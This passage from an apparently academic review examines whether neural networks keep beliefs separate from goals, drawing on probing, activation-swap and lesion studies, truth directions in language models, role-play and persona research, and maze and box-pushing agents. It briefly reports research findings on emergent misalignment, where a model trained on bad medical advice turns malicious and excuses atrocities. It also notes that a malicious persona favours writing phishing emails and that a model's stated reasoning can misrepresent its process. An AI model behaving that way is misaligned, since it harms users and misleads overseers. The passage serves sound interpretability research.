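A third goal would test whether the belief combines with any goal. Suppose a lamp is in the left room and the experimenter tells the network to go to it. Swapping in the belief that the key is on the right should change the network's answer but not its move. If the experimenter then changes the goal to reaching the key, without repeating the swap, the network should go right. The fitting stage should not include the lamp, so that the test shows whether the edited belief works with an unfamiliar goal.

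Answering a question is an action, so the answer is limited evidence of what a network believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models in ordinary conversation have no clear distinction between acting and communicating. If such a model contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement represents its belief. A network with the goal of hiding the key might answer "left" because it believed the key was on the right. The experimenter should therefore keep honest answering as the network's aim in every run, and could add tasks such as drawing a map or choosing which door to lock.

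Parts of this design resemble published experiments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a map of a grid from the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and evaluates the model's moves against that map. This helps distinguish a bad move from a sensible move based on a mistaken map. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where people are going and has a built-in list of the places they believe are open. Changing a person's destination to "closed" on the list reliably reduced the predicted probability that they would go there. The model attributes these beliefs to other people, and the list was built into it, so the result doesn't show that a network would develop a separate belief state of its own.

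### Controls, and results that would count against separation

If the key is in the same place in the donor and recipient, swapping the belief subspace should not change either output, even if the rooms look different or the donor has another goal. The experimenter should also swap random subspaces of the same size, changing the activations by the same amount, because random interventions can also produce the intended behaviour. In one set of experiments in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), interventions based on trained probes made an agent take an intended route 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, but interventions based on random probes also succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

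The two-factor design should count a run as a success only if both the move and the answer match the prediction. Independent random guesses would then succeed 25 per cent of the time. The test still needs checks for dormant pathways and a comparison with rival algorithms such as a lookup table.

Several results would count against a separate belief state:

- The belief swap changes the answer but not the move. The network may have one record for talking and another for acting.
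- The belief swap changes what the network is trying to do, for instance by making it avoid the lamp. Its beliefs and goals then share at least part of a state.
- The decoded location changes when only the prize changes. The state is then more like a preference for a room.
- The swap works for reaching and avoiding the key but fails for other goals. The network may have learned a separate rule for each instruction.

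Failing to find a suitable subspace would be harder to interpret. The network might lack a separate belief state, but it might also store one nonlinearly or keep a backup copy. To make a negative result convincing, researchers would need to show that their method can find a separate state in a similar network built to have one.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer the brain's organisation from injuries. If a patient can speak but not sing, singing might be harder and so more vulnerable to any damage. A second patient who can sing but not speak makes that explanation much less plausible. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) uses speaking and singing as an example of this pattern, which is called a double dissociation. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes another classic contrast, between Broca's aphasia, in which people speak with effort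 and poor grammar but still understand language, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.

The two outputs in the table don't quite meet this standard. Swapping the goal can change the move without changing the answer, but swapping the belief changes both. The experimenter needs another output that depends only on the goal, such as the answer to "are you trying to reach the key or avoid it?" Of the two answers, a belief swap should change only the one about the key's location, and a goal swap should change only the one about the aim. The experimenter would then use the moves to show that these answers reflect states that guide behaviour.

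Researchers have looked for dissociations between other functions in language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a version of the problem with a different answer. On average, this reduced accuracy by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in different domains. The pattern held in both directions between domains, as a double dissociation requires, but it was weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 per cent within the domain and 2.0 per cent across domains.

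This is good evidence that language models can develop specialised groups of neurons without anyone designing them. We can learn little from it about belief and desire, because Han and colleagues put inferring people's beliefs and inferring their goals in the same social domain. Both tasks also concern states the network attributes to others. A network could use the same neurons to work out what Maria believes and what she wants, and still keep its own beliefs and goals separate.

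Whether two functions count as separate can also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared formal language tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, with functional ones, such as recalling capital cities. In five models, they found each task's circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, which hardly suggests a distinct formal system.

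Hanna and colleagues also tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task when they corrupted the rest of the model. On a scale where 0 is the fully corrupted model's performance and 1 is the intact model's, the median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional. When one task was formal and the other functional, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group the circuit came from. These scores are all low, but they separate the two groups more clearly than circuit overlap does. For belief and desire, what a mechanism can do also matters more than whether it has its own connections.

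Damage can also be too general. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) acknowledges that removing one group of parameters severely disrupted its models' predictions, so later effects might reflect a general loss of ability. It recommends varying the amount of damage and comparing lesions that cause equal overall harm. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) controls for severity when comparing damage to comprehension and production. It still withdraws two of its own statistics, one because the comprehension and production scores shared a term that explained the apparent link between them. To avoid this problem, the two-factor design should take its belief and goal scores from separate outputs.

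Breaking a component also doesn't necessarily show what it normally does. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats its lesion results as a stress test and doesn't infer a component's normal function from them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effects of lesions depended on the data used to locate them, while steering worked across many tasks. Both points favour swaps over lesions for studying belief, since a swap gives the network a different belief to act on instead of disabling a component.

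### Telling attitudes apart in a log of thoughts

A double dissociation between belief and desire would still cover only two attitudes. Chalmers has a much broader aim, which he calls propositional interpretability: explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His main challenge to researchers is "thought logging", which means building a second system that lists the first one's most important attitudes as they change. A log for the agent in the key example might contain these entries:

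- Goal: I am in the room with the key.
- Judgement (probability 0.8): the key is in the left room.
- Action: I enter the left room.

A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes that the key is on the left arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from it, such as that the key is on the left or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only active or significant attitudes. Ideally, the log would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

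Chalmers draws on two principles that many philosophical theories share to decide what a state represents. According to the first, this depends on the information the state carries, and so on what causes it. According to the second, it depends on how the system uses the state. Probes mostly rely on the first principle, and interventions on the second. Chalmers also expects any system with beliefs and desires to act, at least roughly, in ways it believes will bring about what it desires. He thinks this is plausibly part of what it means to have beliefs and desires.

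He finds that current methods do little to identify the attitude in each entry. Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there, but they have edited only facts this way, not goals. Probes need labeled examples, and while researchers know where the discs are on an Othello board, they usually have no independent record of a network's goals. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, are better at finding concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge than whole propositions, and it isn't clear that any of the features mark attitudes. A model's written reasoning often includes its goals, but it can be incomplete or misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

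The two-factor swap could supply the missing label in a simple case. The experimenter sets the network's goal, and can then tell from the pattern of moves and answers whether a state functions as a belief or a goal. This would be much harder in ordinary use, where a model may have goals that nobody gave it.

The swap would need an extra step to detect supposition, which is also on Chalmers's list of attitudes. A user might ask, "If the key were on the right, which room should you enter to reach it?" A network that believes the key is on the left should answer "right" but still go left when it has to move. Editing its belief should change where it goes, while editing the supposition should change only its answer. If no edit can change one without the other, belief and supposition may share a state. A network could therefore keep its beliefs completely separate from its goals and still violate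 the uniqueness assumption.

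## Do language models carry an internal mark of what they take to be true?

A language model could internally mark statements as true or false even if what it writes doesn't always match those marks. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such a mark as a tag, perhaps with a level of confidence, that the model combines with other information to produce its output. Researchers usually look for it by training probes on the activations that true and false statements produce, and they can often find a direction that separates the two. It is harder to show that this truth direction tracks truth rather than something correlated with it. The direction may also reflect what a character the model is playing would say, rather than what the model itself takes to be true.

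### Early truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The statements covered subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and Azaria and Mitchell tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes were right between 71 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the language model.

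Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels, on six models and ten sets of questions. On average, it was about 4 per cent more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers, which suggested that it had detected something other than the words the model was likely to produce next.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30B in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), and neither generalised reliably. The probes performed at about chance once the data included sentences with "not". A probe that had learned to detect truth should classify "Paris is not in Germany" correctly if the model understands the sentence.

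Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many features other than truth satisfy Burns and colleagues' consistency test. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, and the unsupervised probe often learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often learned to detect her opinion. Alice's opinion is an attributed belief, so a researcher relying on the consistency test could mistake it for the model's own.

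Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success with supervised probes on LLaMA models. They found directions that separated true from false statements, and adding one to the activations made a model more likely to label a false statement as true. But the direction they found from affirmative statements could differ from the one for negated statements.

Two activations are enough to show how this could happen. Let t be +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let n be +1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not". Suppose a model computes

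h₁ = t and h₂ = t × n.

The second number, h₂, records whether the statement would be true without the "not". For "Paris is not in France", t = −1 and n = −1, so h₂ = 1, because Paris is in France. On affirmative statements h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so a logistic regression probe trained only on affirmative statements will usually weight them equally and use h₁ + h₂. On negated statements that sum is t − t = 0 whether the statement is true or false, so the probe does no better than chance. If a researcher trains the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, h₂ no longer predicts truth by itself, and the probe learns to rely on h₁.

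Lennart Bürger and colleagues found a similar arrangement in real models in 2024, with one direction for truth in general and another that reversed for negated statements. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), their classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of a test set of clear truths and lies, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. That model has 32 layers, so it had separated true from false well before producing any output. The failure on negations therefore seems to have resulted at least partly from narrow training data, which makes it only weak evidence that models have no internal mark of truth.

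A relevant premise in the context should sometimes change whether a model treats a statement as true, but *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probes also often responded to sentences that should have made no difference. The kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the data.

### Applying all four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief-like state. They used linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads. An attention layer contains many heads, and each head moves its own information between tokens.

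Large models did well on accuracy, as their activations strongly distinguished true from false statements. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Coherence was only moderate. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and by testing probes on datasets they had not been trained on. For uniformity, they found that training on varied data produced truth directions consistent across subjects.

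The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes under some standard philosophical accounts. One such account is minimal functionalism, under which, roughly, a state is a belief if it plays the basic causal role of a belief.

This is the most complete case so far that language models have belief-like states, but some of the results support it better than others. The models are moderately coherent, which leaves some doubt about what a model believes when its values for related statements conflict. The uniformity result is weaker evidence because a probe fitted to many subjects will tend to find a direction that works for all of them, even if the model mostly relies on a different direction for each subject. Meeting all four criteria also doesn't show that a model keeps its beliefs separate from its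 desires.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides more specific evidence that models use such a mark. Language models sometimes retract a wrong answer, but usually don't, even when they know enough to recognise the mistake. Probes tended to classify the answers that models stood by as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, even when that classification was wrong. Steering a model along the same kind of direction also changed whether it retracted. A mark of what the model takes to be true should behave this way, just as a person who believes a wrong answer will defend it.

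When a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, a probe on a single token may fail because the information appears only at certain points. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes did barely better than chance at predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS to multiple-choice exam questions. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, succeeded in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. However, a state that predicts the answer "C" might be a plan to write "C" rather than a belief that C is correct.

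### How well a belief holds up

Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although a probe that looked at each statement separately would see no difference. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this. If P is something the model believes, its stability is

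γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) stays above the threshold for belief) ÷ (number of statements x).

Here x ranges over all the other statements in the dataset that the model doesn't disbelieve. If there are 200 of these and P stays above the threshold for 150 of them, γ(P) is 0.75.

To find out what a model believes, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to classify statements as "true", "false" or "neither". The "neither" examples are about invented things, such as a made-up city in a made-up country. A statement counts as a belief if the probe labels it "true", a disbelief if "false", and a suspended belief if "neither". The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave any of the model's beliefs. To estimate Pr(P given x), they gave the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and applied another probe of the same kind.

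Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 or early 2025. Beliefs about where cities are had an average stability of 0.88 in the typical model, compared with 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Different models also tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs, although Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because they used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

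The probabilities were almost never exactly coherent. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of statements met all the theory's conditions. But the typical violation was small, and changing each probability by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject, would have removed it. This is broadly consistent with the moderate coherence that Mendozza and Søgaard found.

To check whether stability affects behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities. They asked each model whether a statement was true, had a simulated user disagree three times, and measured how much the probability of the original answer moved. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below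 zero in one, so the evidence for a link is only suggestive.

There is also a problem with reading γ as a measure of how well beliefs fit together. Suppose a model gives P a probability of 0.8 and an unrelated statement x a probability of 0.6. Learning x shouldn't affect P, so the ordinary conditional probability of P given x is still 0.8. But in the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false, so its probability of being true is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Doubt about an irrelevant statement could therefore make P look unstable. This should matter less for comparing beliefs than for absolute scores, since all of a model's beliefs on a subject are tested against nearly the same statements. Dies and colleagues likewise find that the ranking of beliefs is more reproducible than the scores.

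### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

A truth direction can also stop matching the truth partway through a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and filled in each possible answer in turn. They then trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell right answers from wrong ones. If φ is the probe's score, their measure of success is

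margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)],

added up over all the questions. It is positive if the probe mostly favours the right answers and negative if it mostly favours the wrong ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few deliberately wrong answers. The margin became negative, meaning that the probe now scored false answers above true ones. The probe had probably learned which answer was appropriate, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, labelling the true answers as true in each case, to find a direction that would still separate true answers from false ones on opposite day.

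Next, they replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions related to each conversation. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. In both conversations, its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent, but it fell from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness and from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras.

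These changes seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The margin changed very little when the model had only written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Adding a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier answers, moved the margin part of the way back. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, so greater capability may make the problem worse.

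Contrast-consistent search had the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on general questions with no conversation beforehand. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance, sometimes even on the general questions. Steering the model was also unreliable. Steering along one direction normally made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation it made Gemma more likely to answer "no", although it worked as expected after the conversation about consciousness.

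Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains their results better than a change in what the model believes. Their main probe measures activations after the model has received an answer, so it might detect whether that answer suits the character who is speaking. Training on opposite day rules out one version of this explanation, but may not rule it out for a character who sincerely believes in chakras instead of playing a game. Because the answer is already there when the measurements are taken, they also can't show whether the model uses the probe's direction to choose its answers.

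### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a model can play a part convincingly while its truth direction barely changes. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of particular periods. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light waves travel through a substance called the aether.

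The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also inserted a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checked whether the model stood by it. In a separate test, they checked whether the model relied on the claim in later reasoning.

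The table compares three kinds of further training. Ordinary character training used 300 answers in the character's voice. Deeper character training taught the model a written description of the character's outlook and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The third kind used bad medical advice and produces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples becomes malicious on unrelated subjects too.

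| Training | Rise in the truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary character training, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but it usually dropped the character's false beliefs when questioned about them, often while staying in character. After deeper training, it stuck to those beliefs much more firmly and also began to deny modern facts that the character wouldn't have accepted.

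The comparison with emergent misalignment is imperfect because the claims were different. The 0.28 is for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities, while the other two figures in that row cover a wider range of statements. But Sturgeon and colleagues also trained characters with the same method and amount of data as the misaligned models, and the misaligned models still changed more.

The probe's truth scores were somewhat related to the model's behaviour even for individual statements. After ordinary character training, the model stood by about 7 per cent of claims whose scores were one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The relationship was fairly weak, but it went in the same direction for 14 of the 15 characters.

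These results are hard to reconcile with those of Lampinen and colleagues if both are simply about role-play. The difference might come partly from where the researchers took their measurements. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message, where the model wasn't asserting anything, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's own turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they put the statements in the model's turn. A long conversation in which the model has already made strange claims may affect it more than an instruction to be Darwin does. Running both tests on the same model and conversations would help settle this.

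*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle whether they have beliefs, and that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour instead. The reversals in Gemma support the first claim, but using both probes and behaviour seems better than choosing between them. Behaviour alone would have been misleading about Darwin, since the model fluently asserted things that it abandoned at the first challenge. Probes alone would also have been misleading, because for some kinds of false claim the misaligned models' activations changed little even though what they said changed a lot.

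### The model, the conversation or the persona

If a model's truth direction reverses when it takes on a new character, it is unclear whose belief the direction was measuring. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask what a mind in a language model would be, if there is one, and consider three answers to be the strongest:

- **One conversation.** The mind is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever character it adopts.
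- **One persona in one conversation.** If the persona changes halfway through, a second mind replaces the first.
- **One persona across conversations.** The mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that are at work whenever that persona is active.

They use "persona" to mean a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits that can recur in different conversations. The helpful assistant that developers train is one example, and the malicious character in emergent misalignment may be another. They think Darwin is only a role, which the model can play without changing its underlying persona. Their main evidence for this distinction comes from Sturgeon and colleagues.

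The case for the first answer depends on how much a model carries forward from one token to the next. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 separate connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. This information includes belief-like states, and a new persona in the same conversation can still draw on those formed under the old one. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, similarly kept his memories when an iron rod passed through his brain and changed his personality, and most people would say he was still the same person.

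The case for personas is that their beliefs and values are more consistent than those of a whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations for the model's earlier replies by about 15 per cent towards its usual assistant character. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the original model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. The model therefore seems to reconstruct its persona partly from its past activations, not only from the text. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the experiment is preliminary, and it doesn't show that a persona is a separate mind.

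More important for a test of separate beliefs, a persona can influence beliefs and goals at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Gilg and colleagues that found a direction for how much a model likes a task. With the usual assistant persona, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but with a malicious persona, it is high for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that truth directions can depend on the persona too. An experimenter who tried to change one belief might therefore accidentally switch the persona and change the model's goals as well.

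Beliefs and goals could still have separate states in that case. In the key example, a persona could set both k and g, and an experimenter could still flip k afterwards without affecting g. To test this, the experimenter would have to change the belief while keeping the persona fixed, which they could do without deciding which of the three answers is right.

### Tracking without wanting

Research on belief states in the engineer's sense avoids many of these difficulties because researchers can calculate the exact probabilities an ideal observer would give to the hidden states of the process generating the data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial sequences and checked whether the models' activations contained those probabilities.

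One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. An observer who knows the pattern but starts at an unknown point has to work out which of the three positions comes next. If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the next token must be the random one. The 0 can't have been random, because a random token is always followed by 0. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

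In both cases, the chance that the next token is 0 is one half. But the observer's beliefs about the hidden position differ, and this changes the prediction one step later. After 0 then 1, the token after next is certain to be 0, whereas after 1 then 0, it is 0 only a quarter of the time. An ideal observer updates its probabilities for the hidden position after every token, as with the clues about the key.

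In their first main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each probability distribution over the three states is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer would pass through form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three correct probabilities. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal.

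A map that they fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent, and the pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which distribution went with which sequence, all the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. These results suggest that the fit did not succeed simply because a map from 64 numbers is flexible enough to fit many patterns.

The second process produces two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. An ideal observer has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the correct distributions (R² = 0.95). They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The representations therefore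 contained information about later tokens that wasn't needed to predict the next one. The full distribution was spread over several layers, so a probe on the final layer alone would have missed it.

Later research has extended these results. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary. It also interprets attention as moving information between tokens to build up the distribution. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) applies the theory to a broader class of processes, in which a single list of numbers still determines the probability of every possible future sequence.

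These transformers track the state of a hidden process and update on evidence as a belief should, but they have nothing that resembles a desire. Their training rewarded accurate predictions equally whichever token came next, and their predictions had no effect on the process. A transformer could represent a two-thirds chance that the process is in a given state without having any state that favours one outcome over another. Training does push the weights towards accurate prediction, but the network doesn't need to represent accuracy as a goal. The experiments therefore show that tracking can exist without desire, but they can't show whether a network with both would represent them separately.

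The distribution also differs from a truth mark because it describes the process producing the text and doesn't label any sentence as true or false. In ordinary language, though, part of that process is a speaker who may or may not be reliable. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Ravfogel and others suggesting that truth directions emerge because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who has just claimed that garlic cures malaria is more likely to make another false medical claim, so a model could predict text better by tracking both whether each claim is true and how reliable the speaker is. These would be two different states, one about malaria and one about the speaker. A probe trained on ordinary statements could easily confuse them, because what is true and what a reliable speaker would say are usually the same.

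## Can a network's beliefs be changed without changing its goals?

To test whether beliefs and goals are separate, researchers need a network that seems to have both. Reinforcement learning can produce one. It makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward, and the trained network often behaves as if it were trying to get something.

### The cheese vector

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves an agent through mazes. Another team had trained it to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the split, predicted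 its choice with 82 per cent accuracy.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Eleven of them track the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's preferred move at the split in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese.

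To make a "cheese vector", they took the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted the activations for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. The agent may have stopped wanting the cheese, or the network may have lost its record that there was any. Suppose that

pull towards the cheese = b × v,

where b is 1 if the network registers cheese at that spot and 0 if it doesn't, and v is how strongly cheese attracts it. The pull disappears if either number becomes zero, and an observer sees the same thing in both cases.

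Most of the evidence suggests that the subtraction removed a belief rather than a goal. After the subtraction, the agent often behaved as it did when the researchers removed the cheese, although in a few mazes its behaviour differed. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction removed a general desire for cheese, the position shouldn't matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that the subtraction probably stops the network from seeing cheese at a particular location.

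However, a high activation at some square could mean "there is cheese here" or "this square is worth reaching". The cheese was always worth reaching during training, so the network didn't need to represent these separately. The experiments can't distinguish the two, because a value can be as specific to one square as a belief can.

Mini and colleagues made a second vector from the difference between a maze and a version of it with a path to the extreme top right. Adding this vector drew the agent towards that corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector could produce both vectors' effects at once. They suspect that the second vector raises the priority of reaching the corner, which would make it more like a desire. But they obtained it by changing the maze's layout, so it might instead encode that a path is open. In that case, both vectors changed the network's information about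 what was in the maze.

To tell whether subtracting the cheese vector changes a belief or a desire, an experimenter would need a network that uses the cheese's location for more than one purpose. Suppose someone retrained the network to reach or avoid the cheese on instruction, so that v is 1 or −1. If the subtraction removes the belief, then b = 0 and the pull is zero under both instructions. If it instead lowers the value of the cheese by 1, the pull falls from 1 to 0 under the instruction to reach the cheese and from −1 to −2 under the instruction to avoid it, which would make the agent avoid it more strongly. A second output that reported the cheese's location would also help, because only losing the belief should make the report inaccurate. Retraining might change how the network represents cheese, though, so the result would strictly apply only to the retrained network.

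An easier test would put two pieces of cheese in one maze and subtract the vector for one of them. If the agent still went to the other piece, it wouldn't have lost a general desire for cheese. But this test couldn't distinguish a belief about a square from a value attached to that square.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that a network trained on this game forms plans. For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board, and the plans they decoded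 became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. These edits usually made the agent walk the long way. Similar edits made it push a box the long way 56 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for vectors from random probes.

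This is good evidence that the plan guides the agent's behaviour. But a "never" on a square might mean that the agent won't go there, that a wall is in the way, or that going there would be a bad idea. Any of these would send the agent along the other route. The goal was also the same in every level, so these edits couldn't separate the plan from the goal.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got further with a network of the same design. They inspected each of its 96 channels and found that 59 represent the future path of the agent or a box. Another eight mostly represent where the targets are, though some represent the agent or the boxes. The network therefore seems to store part of its record of the board in different channels from its plan.

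Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it in the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The test is less informative about the network's record of the board, because the network could recompute that record from its latest observation, which shows the targets and walls but not the plan.

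The plan and the value of following it seem harder to separate. Targets create positive activation in the path channels for moves that lead to them, while obstacles create negative activation, which can spread back along a route until the network drops it. When a square has activations for two directions, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore think that these activations partly resemble estimates of how good each move is. (Networks that learn only such estimates merge facts and goals more thoroughly.) The resemblance is limited because longer routes don't have weaker activations, even though training penalized each step by 0.1 points. Shorter routes tend to win because the network builds each route from both ends, which meet sooner when the route is short.

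These results suggest that the network's representations of the board and its plan are partly separate. They provide little evidence about desire, because the network's only task was to get boxes onto targets. Its weights could always produce the appropriate moves without any state that recorded this aim. An experimenter could change the network's belief about where a target was by altering the target's recorded position, but this would not change the network's aim.

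### Do language models have a desire side?

A language model can receive a new goal with every prompt, which makes it more suitable for testing whether beliefs and goals can be changed separately. It is less clear that anything inside it counts as a desire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but consider the evidence about desires inconclusive. They consider two philosophical traditions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, while representationalists require internal states with the right roles.

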